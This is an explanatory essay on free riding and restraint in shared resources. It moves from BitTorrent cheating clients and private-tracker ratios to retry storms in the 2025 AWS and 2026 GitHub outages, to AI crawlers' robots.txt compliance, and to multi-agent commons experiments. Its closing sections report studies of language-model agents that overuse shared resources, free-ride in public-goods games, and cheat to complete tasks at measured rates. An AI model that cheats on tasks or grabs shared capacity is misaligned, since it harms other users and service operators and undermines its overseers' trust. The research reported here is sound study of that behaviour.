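Most people never choose a congestion control algorithm, so we can learn little from TCP about what they would do if the choice were easy. File sharing is a better test. In a peer-to-peer network, users download files from one another's computers instead of from a central server. They choose their own program, called a client, and can usually limit how much it uploads. Uploading helps strangers but uses the user's own bandwidth, so a selfish user has a reason to download without uploading.

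Most users of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, were free riders who downloaded files without sharing any. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled the network's messages for 24 hours. They found that almost 70% of users shared no files and that the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses to searches. They warned that such networks might collapse. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* disputes this with models in which a network works well despite a lot of free riding. Free riding on Gnutella took no skill because users simply had to share nothing, whereas cheating at TCP usually means altering the operating system. This difference supports the view that TCP users restrained themselves partly because cheating took effort.

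### BitTorrent's rule

Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent so that people who uploaded more would download faster. The program splits a file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte. A server called a tracker gives each newcomer the addresses of some of the peers, the other computers that are downloading or sharing the same file. All the peers for one file form a swarm. They tell each other which pieces they have and exchange the ones they lack. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, explains how a peer decides where to send data:

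1. It measures how fast each of the others has been sending it data, averaged over about 20 seconds.
2. Every ten seconds it ranks them by that speed and uploads to the fastest. By default it serves four peers at a time.
3. At any moment it also uploads to one peer regardless of how much that peer has sent, and it switches to a different one every 30 seconds.
4. If a peer sends it no piece for over a minute, it stops uploading to that peer, except as one of these trials.

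The trials give newcomers their first pieces to trade and help established peers find faster partners. Cohen compared the rule to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

The rule gives a peer no reason to keep uploading once it has the whole file. A peer that does so anyway is called a seed.

### Downloading without uploading

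Trials and seeds both supply data to peers without requiring uploads in return. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moore and colleagues, 2006) presented BitThief, a client that exploited this. BitThief never uploaded real data, yet it downloaded entire files and reached high speeds even in swarms without seeds.

Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, tested a similar client. It asked the tracker for more addresses every 15 seconds and connected to every peer it learned of, while a normal client connected to at most 50. This gave it more chances to be chosen for a trial and to find seeds. It finished before a normal client in 12 of 15 public swarms.

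The researchers then ran their own swarms of about 300 downloaders with equal speed limits, and varied the proportion of free riders.

| Free riders | Average download time, free riders | Average download time, normal clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 s |
| 10% | 823 s | 872 s |
| 40% | 1,299 s | 1,290 s |
| 60% | 1,720 s | 1,581 s |

Users benefited from free riding while it was rare. When free riders were in the majority, there were too few uploaders to serve everyone, and the uploaders increasingly served one another. If users cared only about speed, they would therefore stop switching to free riding once around 40% of them were doing it, but by then everyone's downloads would take about 75% longer than in a swarm without free riders. Users who also wanted to save their upload capacity might keep switching beyond that point.

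Free riders fared worse outside these tests. In January 2007, a contributor to the thread *Google wants to be your Internet* on a network operators' mailing list wrote that anyone could turn a standard client into a BitThief by changing a few settings. He added that this hurt performance badly in practice, but that a patient user could still get anything.

### Uploading just enough

A user can also exploit BitTorrent while continuing to upload. A peer divides its upload capacity equally among the peers it serves, so it often sends a partner far more than it needs to. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues modeled this using measured upload speeds in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*. They found that a peer sending 100 kilobytes per second to each partner could cut this to 15 and reduce its chance of getting data back by only 1%. A further cut to 10 would reduce that chance by roughly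 40%.

Their client, BitTyrant, estimates how much it must send to each peer to get data back, and how much it will then receive. It ranks peers by estimated data received per unit sent and serves them in that order until its upload capacity runs out. If a peer returns data for three rounds, BitTyrant sends it 10% less. If the peer returns nothing, BitTyrant sends it 20% more.

Suppose a BitTyrant client can upload 30 kilobytes per second and is connected to three peers. The first peer sends 40 kilobytes per second if the client uploads 10 to it, the second sends 30 for 15, and the third sends 20 for 20. The client uploads to the first two, sending 25 kilobytes per second in total and receiving 70.

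Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and Azureus, then the most popular client, side by side in 114 real swarms with the same upload limit. BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast as Azureus in the median swarm and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the swarms.

The researchers also tested what would happen if everyone used BitTyrant, in a swarm of 350 computers. Downloads became faster on average as long as users still contributed all their upload capacity, because BitTyrant put fast peers' capacity to use sooner. But with BitTyrant, fast users can also see how much of their uploading brings them nothing in return. When the researchers capped fast peers at the point where further uploading stopped helping them, the average download time for a slow peer rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Even a peer that uploaded 100 kilobytes per second waited 190 seconds instead of 108.

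Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well because most people used their client unmodified and did not try to cheat. They released BitTyrant to the public, and by August 2007 people had downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times, according to *Building BitTyrant, a (more) strategic BitTorrent client* (2007). Downloads do not show how many people kept using it or withheld spare capacity. Hales and Patarin had earlier proposed that BitTorrent worked because users abandon swarms full of selfish peers, so generous swarms survive.

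### An auction instead of tit-for-tat

The best response to a tit-for-tat player is to cooperate every time, but Levin, LaCurts and colleagues pointed out in *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) that the best response to a BitTorrent peer is to send just enough to stay among the peers it serves. They described this as an auction in which peers bid with upload bandwidth and every winner gets the same prize.

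Their remedy was to reward each peer in proportion to what it sends. If a peer has upload capacity B and receives bⱼ from peer j, it returns

B × bⱼ / Σb,

where Σb is the total it receives from everyone. Johari and Tsitsiklis divided a link by the same formula, with money in place of bandwidth. The table compares the two rules for a peer that has a capacity of 120 and, under BitTorrent's rule, rewards the top three senders. It leaves out trials.

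| Peer | Sends | Gets under BitTorrent's rule | Gets under proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Under BitTorrent's rule, A can cut its contribution from 30 to 6 and still receive 40. It can receive even more by posing as two peers that send 11 each, which brings in 80 for a total contribution of 22. With proportional shares, the cut to 6 would reduce what A receives from 60 to 20, and splitting 22 between two identities would bring in no more than sending it under one.

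The proportional rule is not quite a Nash equilibrium, because a peer does slightly better by sending nothing to the partners that offer the worst return. But in simulations, even a peer that knew everyone's capacity and bids improved its download speed by less than 1%.

Levin and colleagues built a client, PropShare, that allocated 80% of its upload capacity by this formula and used the rest to try new partners. In tests on 21 public swarms, it was faster than standard BitTorrent in all but one and about as fast as BitTyrant. In a controlled swarm of BitTyrant users, a single PropShare client finished in 71 seconds on average, compared with 87 for another BitTyrant client. But downloads took about 107 seconds in a swarm of only PropShare clients, so the stronger incentives slowed downloads.

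PropShare doesn't remove every opportunity to cheat. Levin and colleagues found that a peer could keep others interested for longer by hiding some of the pieces it had. When all peers did this, downloads took 12% longer on average.

### Communities that keep accounts

Neither rule gives anyone a reason to stay as a seed. Some private communities dealt with this by giving each member an account and recording how much they uploaded and downloaded. Members whose ratio of uploads to downloads fell too low could lose access.

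Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, in *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, observed more than half a million peers in five communities in late 2009.

| Community | Overall requirement | Median download speed (kilobits per second) | Median time as a seed (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay | None | 333 | 1.8 |
| EZTV | None | 294 | 4.7 |
| TVTorrents | Earn credit by uploading, spend it on downloads | 1,362 | 17.9 |
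| TorrentLeech | Ratio of at least 0.4 | 1,030 | 16.8 |
| PolishTracker | Ratio of at least 0.55 | 1,331 | 20.2 |

In the private communities, downloads were three to five times as fast and members seeded for much longer. Some of the difference may come from who joined, because these communities were invitation-only and attracted heavy users with fast connections. In TVTorrents, seeds supplied almost all the data from about two hours after a file appeared, so BitTorrent's own rule hardly mattered.

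The accounts could also penalize members who were willing to upload. Every byte that one member downloads is a byte that another uploads, so the ratio of uploads to downloads for a whole community is always 1. Suppose 100 members each download 10 gigabytes, and the ten with the fastest lines upload 55 gigabytes each. That leaves 450 gigabytes for the other 90 to upload, or 5 each, for a ratio of 0.5. Under PolishTracker's rule, all 90 would be in danger of losing their accounts.

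*Systemic Risk and User-Level Performance in Private P2P Communities* describes how a community can stop working if its members have too little credit to download, or so much that they don't need to upload. In *Fast Download but Eternal Seeding*, Jia, Rahman and colleagues (2011) report that members have to stay online as seeds for extremely long periods to keep up their ratios, because so many others are offering the same files. Keeping accounts also gives members a reason to falsify them, and Locher and colleagues found that sharing communities created many incentives to cheat.

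### Why flows at a router cannot do the same

Piatek and colleagues list the conditions under which tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments: many repeated games, lasting identities and no collusion. BitTorrent partly meets these conditions. Two peers can trade for many ten-second rounds, and each can measure what the other sends and cut the other off without harming anyone else. Free riders did best where the conditions failed, which was when peers gave strangers a first trial and when seeds uploaded without needing anything in return. Private communities tracked each member's whole history instead of a single download, but they needed a central record to do it.

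Senders that share a router cannot do the same because, as Floyd and Fall pointed out, they have no information about the flows they compete with. Even a sender that could identify a cheating flow could not punish only that flow. If one of ten flows cheats and another speeds up in retaliation, the eight honest flows lose bandwidth too. BitTorrent shows that software can reward strangers for cooperating, at least roughly, but its method does not work for TCP.

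### LEDBAT: yielding to other traffic

BitTorrent traffic shares routers with other people's traffic, and the protocol's reward for uploading gives clients no reason to hold back there. BitTorrent's developers nevertheless helped write an algorithm that yields to other traffic. The IETF published it as an Experimental specification, *Low Extra Delay Background Transport (LEDBAT)* (Shalunov et al., 2012).

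LEDBAT measures how long packets take to travel from sender to receiver. It treats the lowest recent figure as the delay of an empty path and anything above that as time spent in queues. For each round trip, the congestion window changes by up to

(target − queuing delay) / target

packets, where the target is at most 100 milliseconds. With that target and no queue, the window grows by one packet, as Reno's does. At 50 milliseconds of queuing it grows by half a packet, and at 150 it shrinks by half a packet. On a link with a large buffer, the queue built by a Reno or CUBIC flow makes the LEDBAT flow retreat almost completely. If the buffer is too small to hold 100 milliseconds of data, LEDBAT never sees enough delay to retreat and competes much like standard TCP.

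Bortzmeyer (2012), in *RFC 6817*, presented the aim as being a good citizen of the network, which fits the explanation that a norm kept the Internet stable. But BitTorrent's developers also had practical reasons to adopt LEDBAT. Suppose a home line uploads 1 megabit per second through a modem with a 128-kilobyte buffer. Ordinary TCP uploads can fill that buffer and delay everything else the household sends, including web requests and phone calls, by about a second. LEDBAT keeps the delay near a tenth of a second, so the user has less reason to switch the program off. Few people mind if a large background download takes somewhat longer because it yields to other traffic.

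Internet providers were a second source of pressure. Some were already limiting BitTorrent's speed by early 2007, and Comcast's interruption of BitTorrent transfers became public later that year. A client that gave way to other customers' traffic weakened the case for such measures. The specification doesn't show how much this influenced BitTorrent's developers. But on a home line, an upload that yields to other traffic benefits the uploader's own household most, so self-interest alone could explain the choice.

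## Whether automated clients and AI agents slow down when a service is overloaded

An AI agent that opens a web page or calls a programming interface (API) sends packets like any other program. The operating system normally controls their rate through TCP, so the agent's traffic slows down after packet losses regardless of the language model's output. This keeps the network link from collapsing, but it doesn't protect the server from small requests that take a lot of computation to answer. For example, a thousand 500-byte requests per second need only 4 megabits per second, yet each one may require a database search.

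The strain from agents falls on websites, code hosts and APIs. An overloaded service can reply with an error code, such as 429 ("Too Many Requests") or 503 ("Service Unavailable"), and can include the number of seconds to wait. The client's developer decides whether it waits, gives up or retries at once, just as TCP's response to congestion depended on the people who wrote the software in 1986.

### How retries multiply the load

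Retrying a failed request usually helps if the fault was momentary, but during an overload it makes things worse, as early retransmission did on the ARPANET. Several layers of software may also retry independently. Suppose an app calls a gateway, the gateway calls a service, and the service queries a database. If the app, gateway and service each retry a failed call three times, each makes up to four attempts, and one user request can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries.

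A small overload is enough to set this off. Suppose the database can complete 100 queries per second and users need 110. One request in 11 must then fail for good, which happens only when all of its attempts fail. If a fraction p of attempts fail and each request gets up to m attempts,

pᵐ = 1/11,

and the database receives 100/(1 − p) queries per second.

| Retry rule | Queries per second |
|---|---|
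| No retries | 110 |
| Three retries at one layer | 222 |
| Three retries at each of three layers | About 2,700 |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | At most 121 |

Rejecting a query also takes some work, which the calculation leaves out. The database therefore completes fewer than 100 queries, more attempts fail, and the load rises further. Like the collapse Nagle described, this state can continue after the burst that started it has ended.

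### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On October 20, 2025, retries kept an internal system overloaded at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing capacity to much of the web. An automation fault had emptied the address record for DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but by then the internal system had lost its leases on many of the physical servers it managed. It tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

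Amazon's official summary calls this state "congestive collapse". Engineers ended it by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines to clear their queues. The clients that kept retrying were Amazon's own conventional software, so neither selfishness nor AI caused the collapse.

### GitHub's outage of August 17, 2026

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store and test their code, had a similar failure ten months later. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) puts its length at 7 hours and 47 minutes and describes it as a failure of capacity. Its status report, copied in Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026), gives the sequence:

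1. Traffic reached a new peak, and a helper process that handled a service's network connections hit its limit on simultaneous requests.
2. GitHub's scaling rule watched the main service but not the helper, so it added no capacity.
3. Requests backed up until four load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, ran out of room for connections.
4. Logins failed across many services, and GitHub's own retries overloaded its internal load balancers.

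At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of downloads of code archives and raw files. Most services recovered within about three hours. The service that issues login tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took more than four hours longer. Slow replies had triggered a hidden bug that made the code editor VS Code request tokens repeatedly. Traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000.

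The reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) pointed out in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* that nobody could fix every copy of the editor during an outage. GitHub instead blocked the token requests at its load balancers and let them back in gradually, in effect imposing a slow start from the server's side.

Microsoft makes VS Code and owns GitHub, so it had a strong incentive to make the editor back off. A bug still kept the editor from doing so, much as a fault did with an ARPANET computer in 1983.

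The share of the load that came from AI tools is less clear. GitHub reported that monthly commits (saved changes to code) had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion, but did not attribute the outage to AI. Bishop (2026), in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, wrote that AI coding tools had increased demand faster than GitHub had planned for, and The Stack, in *1 month, 5 outages*, blamed too many people and too many agents. According to *GitHub Reliability Crisis* (2026), a set of online notes, GitHub's technology chief had publicly blamed agents for its problems that spring. The headline of GitHub's yearly activity report, listed under its August availability report (GitHub, 2026), also links record commits to developers who build with agents. Agents probably explain much of the growth, while the scaling rule and the retries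 explain why a traffic peak became an eight-hour outage.

### The standard remedies

Engineers have three main ways to stop retries from feeding an overload:

- **Backoff with random delay.** The client waits longer after each failure, as TCP does, and adds a random amount. If 100 clients fail together and all wait exactly one second, they return together. If each picks a moment in the next ten seconds, about ten return per second.
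- **Retry budgets.** The client limits retries to a fixed share of its requests, such as 10%.
- **Load shedding.** The service rejects excess requests early, starting with the least important, so that it can finish the rest.

Backoff alone works best for short overloads. If demand stays above capacity, a client that waits longer between attempts but still makes four of them sends just as many requests in the long run, unless a retry budget limits the total.

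After its August incidents, GitHub began applying retry limits, budgets and variable timeouts to calls between its own services. When a burst of events overwhelmed a database on August 26, GitHub had no automatic way to limit incoming work, so engineers did it by hand and at first set the limits slightly too high.

Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who had written about how Google handles overload, thought GitHub was wrong to blame the outage on a shortage of capacity. *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as arguing that every system has limited capacity, and that the real fault was that GitHub's collapsed instead of degrading gracefully. He thought a rejected client should not retry and should reduce its sending rate, and that one customer's overload should not affect anyone else. This combines the remedies of 1988 with fair queuing. The service can isolate customers by itself, but it needs clients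 to slow down to avoid spending its capacity on rejecting requests.

### HiveMind: AIMD for a group of agents

AI agents also send requests to the companies whose language models they run on, and these companies limit how many requests and how much text each customer can send per minute. In *HIVEMIND* (April 2026), Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues described running 11 coding agents at once on one account. Three failed after connection errors, each having used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text. An agent that fails halfway through a task loses the context it has built up, so it can lose far more from a dropped request than TCP does from a dropped packet.

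Their remedy is HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the model's API. The agents need no changes. HiveMind holds requests in a queue, tracks the provider's limits, caps each agent's use of tokens and retries failed requests itself, with exponential backoff and a random delay. It also applies AIMD, the rule of small increases and large cuts, to the number c of requests in progress:

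- if the average response time is within its target, c rises by 0.5;
- if responses are too slow or a request fails, c falls by half.

If HiveMind has eight requests in progress, one error cuts the number to four, and eight good intervals bring it back to eight. If at least half of a recent batch of 20 requests fail, HiveMind stops sending for ten seconds and then tests the service with a single request.

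Agyemang and colleagues compared agents with and without HiveMind on a simulated API.

| Scenario | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 50 agents | 100% | 0% |
| 11 agents, modelled on the real incident | 73% | 18% |
| 20 agents, tight limit and frequent errors | 100% | 10% |

AIMD contributed little to this. In separate runs of the 11-agent scenario, seven agents died when the researchers turned off HiveMind's retries, but only one died when they turned off AIMD. That one death may be chance, since the complete system's losses also varied, from no agents in this set of runs to two in the main test.

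The comparison also overstates HiveMind's benefit, because the agents without it gave up at the first error they could not recover from. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would all return at once and hit the limit again, but they did not test agents that used backoff and random delays. On two real model servers running on local machines, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests themselves.

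HiveMind coordinates agents that belong to one user and share one allowance, so that user benefits when the agents take turns instead of crowding each other out. It gives nobody a reason to slow down for another customer.

### How much traffic comes from bots

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, announced in June 2026 that bots were requesting more web pages than humans. PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026) puts the bots' share at 57.4% for the week ending June 5. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* labels this measure as the share of HTTP requests for HTML, the basic text and structure of a web page. It excludes images, video and most of what apps send, and it counts requests rather than bytes.

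Other measures give lower figures. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) used Cloudflare's data on all web requests, and *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026) gave a similar figure for early 2026. The French company Thales uses its own method and dates the crossover to 2023, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

| What is counted | Period | Bots' share |
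|---|---|---|
| Requests for HTML pages (Cloudflare) | Week to June 5, 2026 | 57.4% |
| All web requests (Cloudflare) | Third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% |
| All web traffic (Cloudflare) | First quarter of 2026 | 30.5% |
| Bot traffic by Thales's method | 2026 report | 53% |

The first two rows probably differ because a person's browser also fetches a page's images and scripts, while many bots fetch only the text.

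Most bots are not AI agents. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot vs. Mensch* defines bot traffic as anything that is not human, which includes search engines and monitoring tools, but Wheatley (2026) reported the June figure as agent traffic in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*. In Weiss's data, AI crawlers made up 21.8% of bot traffic, or about 7% of all web traffic. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms is growing much faster. The security firm HUMAN measured a 7,851% increase in a year, according to Osmonbekov, though crawlers gathering training data still accounted for about two thirds of AI-driven traffic.

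Site operators have less income to pay for this load. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that human visits to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of site fell by as much as 40% in under a year. *Beware the Bots*, a November 2026 CircleID column by the consultant Doug Dawson, finds no big effect yet on internet providers' lines to homes, but describes sudden bursts of traffic that make capacity harder to plan. Lumen, a large network operator, has started to bill bot networks for the data they send instead of the size of their connection.

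### Whether AI crawlers obey requests to hold back

A website can ask bots to avoid certain pages by publishing a file called robots.txt. Many sites also use it to request a crawl delay, a minimum time between visits. Compliance is voluntary. In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether bots comply by changing the file on a busy university website every two weeks (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). They requested a 30-second crawl delay in one version, asked most bots to keep to one section in the next, and asked most bots to stay out entirely in the last.

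The first column of figures shows how often a crawler left at least 30 seconds between visits. The other columns show the share of its requests that the file allowed.

| Crawler | Operator | 30-second delay | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
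| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The operators of five of the crawlers had promised to obey the file, but Perplexity and ByteDance had not. A smaller study cited by Kim and colleagues had found that six AI crawlers obeyed the file as their operators had promised, and that Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise, ignored it. Promises matched behavior less closely in the larger test, where Applebot mostly kept crawling when asked to stay out.

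The high compliance scores for the 30-second delay are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. Many bots already waited that long between visits before they were asked to, and Kim and colleagues counted a single visit as compliance. They also measured the time between visits separately for each network address. If a crawler used 100 addresses and each waited 30 seconds, it would score 100% while making 200 requests a minute. TCP-friendliness has a similar weakness because it is judged per connection, and a client can open several at once. However, some violations came from impostors using a well-known crawler's name, so an operator's score may understate how well its own crawler behaved.

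The requested crawl delay is also the same whether the site is idle or about to fail. The closest equivalent of a lost packet is a 429 or 503 reply, and the study did not test how crawlers respond to those.

### From requests to enforcement

Site operators are relying less on crawlers to comply voluntarily. In mid-2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites, and Weiss and colleagues call such enforcement far more effective than robots.txt. Cloudflare sells these tools, so it is not a neutral judge of them. By default, its 2026 controls, described in *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, admit search crawlers and block training crawlers and agents. A crawler with several purposes gets the strictest setting that applies to any of them.

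To block clients by purpose, a site must know who is sending the requests. *The agent era* describes Web Bot Auth, in which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request so that the site can verify the agent's operator. The site can then give one operator's agents their own limit, much as a fair-queuing router gives each sender its own queue. Unsigned visitors remain a problem because detection systems miss some bots and block some people by mistake.

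The third and least developed approach is charging. Sites on Cloudflare's network send bots more than a billion "Payment Required" replies a day, but Cloudflare concedes that these often get no response, partly because there has been no standard way to pay. It supports a payment protocol called x402 to provide one. Its earlier service for charging crawlers had not caught on by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is pay to crawl*. The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet. Cloudflare's ready to cash in* reports that the company now talks of charging agents fractions of a cent per request.

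Even a tiny fee would give operators a reason to fix their retry rules. At a hundredth of a cent per request, an agent that opens 50 pages would pay half a cent, while a client stuck in a loop of 1,000 requests per second would pay $360 an hour. But unlike the congestion prices Kelly analysed, a fixed fee is the same at a quiet hour as during an outage, so it discourages waste in general but doesn't signal when a client should slow down.

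## The case for and against expecting AI agents to keep the norm

Until services can charge more when they are busy or reject excess requests with little computing effort, they depend on clients to wait, as the Internet depended on senders to slow down after 1988. Whether AI agents will wait depends on who writes their default settings and on how language models behave when they share a limited resource.

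### Why agents might hold back

TCP congestion control spread because a handful of operating system makers wrote it into code that users never changed. Similarly, a few companies make the most widely used language models and much of the software that connects them to websites and tools. If that software waits after an overload reply, most users' agents will wait too. A company whose agents make up most of a service's load also has the same reason to hold back as a dominant operating system maker, because aggressive retries would mainly hurt its own customers.

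Developers can also train a model to respect limits in general, whereas TCP's rule covers only congestion on a network path. A model can read an error message or a site's terms and apply the reason for a limit to a situation its developer did not foresee. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether training models towards outcomes that benefit the group, or instructing them by default to pursue such outcomes, would keep large populations of agents cooperating.

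Operators of AI agents may be easier to hold responsible than the senders of the 1990s were. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents identify themselves and that sites limit their request rates instead of blocking them. An anonymous agent acting for one person would get the same free allowance as an anonymous human visitor, and sites would block agents only for malicious behaviour. A site that knows who operates an agent can cut off all of that operator's agents, bill the operator or sue.

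### Why they might not

Users judge an agent mainly on whether it finishes their task. Waiting delays the task and mostly benefits strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents from different organisations that share a resource, such as API credit. It argues that an agent told to limit its use soon loses out to others that take more, so one organisation cannot protect the resource by instructing its own agents well.

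Cheating also takes less skill than it used to. An agent that writes code can build its own booster program of the kind Felten thought someone could sell. Removing the wait from a retry loop takes a one-line change, and with QUIC an agent could even supply its own congestion control.

Copies of one model can overload a service even when none of them is greedy. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could complete six jobs per round, and the smaller one could complete two. In one test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose the larger server, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all moved to the smaller server, which completed two jobs, and the remaining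 eight all moved back. Two jobs were still unfinished after three rounds, although the servers could have finished all 16 in two rounds. The same sequence occurred in all 12 groups.

Another test began with nine unfinished jobs, one round left, and a record showing that the larger server had recovered from a failure. In all 24 trials in which the instructions explained how recovery worked, every agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose that server, which completed six jobs while the other stood idle. If each agent had picked the larger server with a probability of three quarters, they would have completed an average of about 7.4 jobs out of a possible eight. Random choice helps for the same reason that random retry delays do. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, agents running two of the models spread their requests better.

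*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that groups of four large models overloaded a resource with room for two in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 31% for agents that flip a coin. The paper cautions that its runs differed in more than model size. Spare capacity may matter more than the agents' sophistication. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that varied agents that learned from experience caused less overload than random choice when a resource could serve more than about half of them at once, and more when it could serve fewer. Most of his tests used very small language models.

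### Users who copy what works

Even if every company ships a polite default, users can change the instructions or the model. Willis and colleagues give the example of an API that many people's assistants share and that slows down for everyone when use is heavy. They asked three small models to write strategies for three games of this kind and turn the strategies into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the agent itself. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of anyone whose assistant earned more.

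The table gives the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users still choosing the group's interest (4 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% / 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% / 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% / 19% |

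A small group may happen to contain only cooperative agents, which then do so well that others copy them. That rarely happens in a group of 64, where a selfish agent gains from the restraint of many others. The Claude and GPT models were still capable of restraint, and kept the shared resource productive in groups of up to 256 when every agent was instructed to cooperate.

The simulation probably overstates how fast users would defect, because it leaves out brand loyalty and the effort of switching. The users Felten describes could also have copied a successful cheat, and few did. But changing an assistant's instructions is much easier than installing a different version of TCP.

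### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which tests whether language models can avoid using up a shared resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the lake refills. If one takes 30 and the others 10, only 30 tons remain, which grow to 60, and a second month like that empties the lake. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and clean water.

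A run counts as a success if the resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in eight of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the other models never succeeded. When the researchers stopped agents running on the better models from talking to each other, overuse rose by about a fifth. The agents had mostly used their conversations to agree on limits.

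Piatti and colleagues also let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The success rate fell to 33.3% (five of 15 runs). That is a small difference for so few runs, but the catches also became much less equal. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. TCP has no mechanism for existing flows to persuade a newcomer that ignores packet loss to slow down.

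A different change supports the claim that models can act on the reason for a limit. The researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating how large a catch would shrink the stock if everyone took that much. The resource then lasted four months longer on average.

These models are now old, but later ones have not simply solved the problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, became free riders in public goods games. Rehm (2026) returned to the fishery with eight newer small and mid-sized models in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Each agent needed seven tons a month to stay in the game. In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, and they were bound by the result. The table shows how often the fishery lasted 12 rounds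 without any agent starving.

| Supply of fish | No laws | Agents' own laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for everyone | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the first row is only suggestive, because it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Scarcity had a much clearer effect. When there were just enough fish, the agents had to save early for a later shortage, and they almost always failed.

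Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar threshold. Four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model shared an energy reserve that refilled over time, and they could not communicate. They preserved the reserve as long as their total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, though they could have avoided this by cutting their flexible demand. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to their own future supply, so the failure came from short-sightedness as well as self-interest.

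Unlike a fishery, an overloaded web service usually regains its capacity soon after the excess requests stop, so brief overuse does no lasting damage. In other ways, agents on the web face a harder task than the agents in GovSim, because they are far more numerous, cannot see one another's requests and have no meeting at the end of each month.

### What cheating rates reveal about sharing

Newer evidence covers the strongest current models but a different kind of behaviour. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8%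 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

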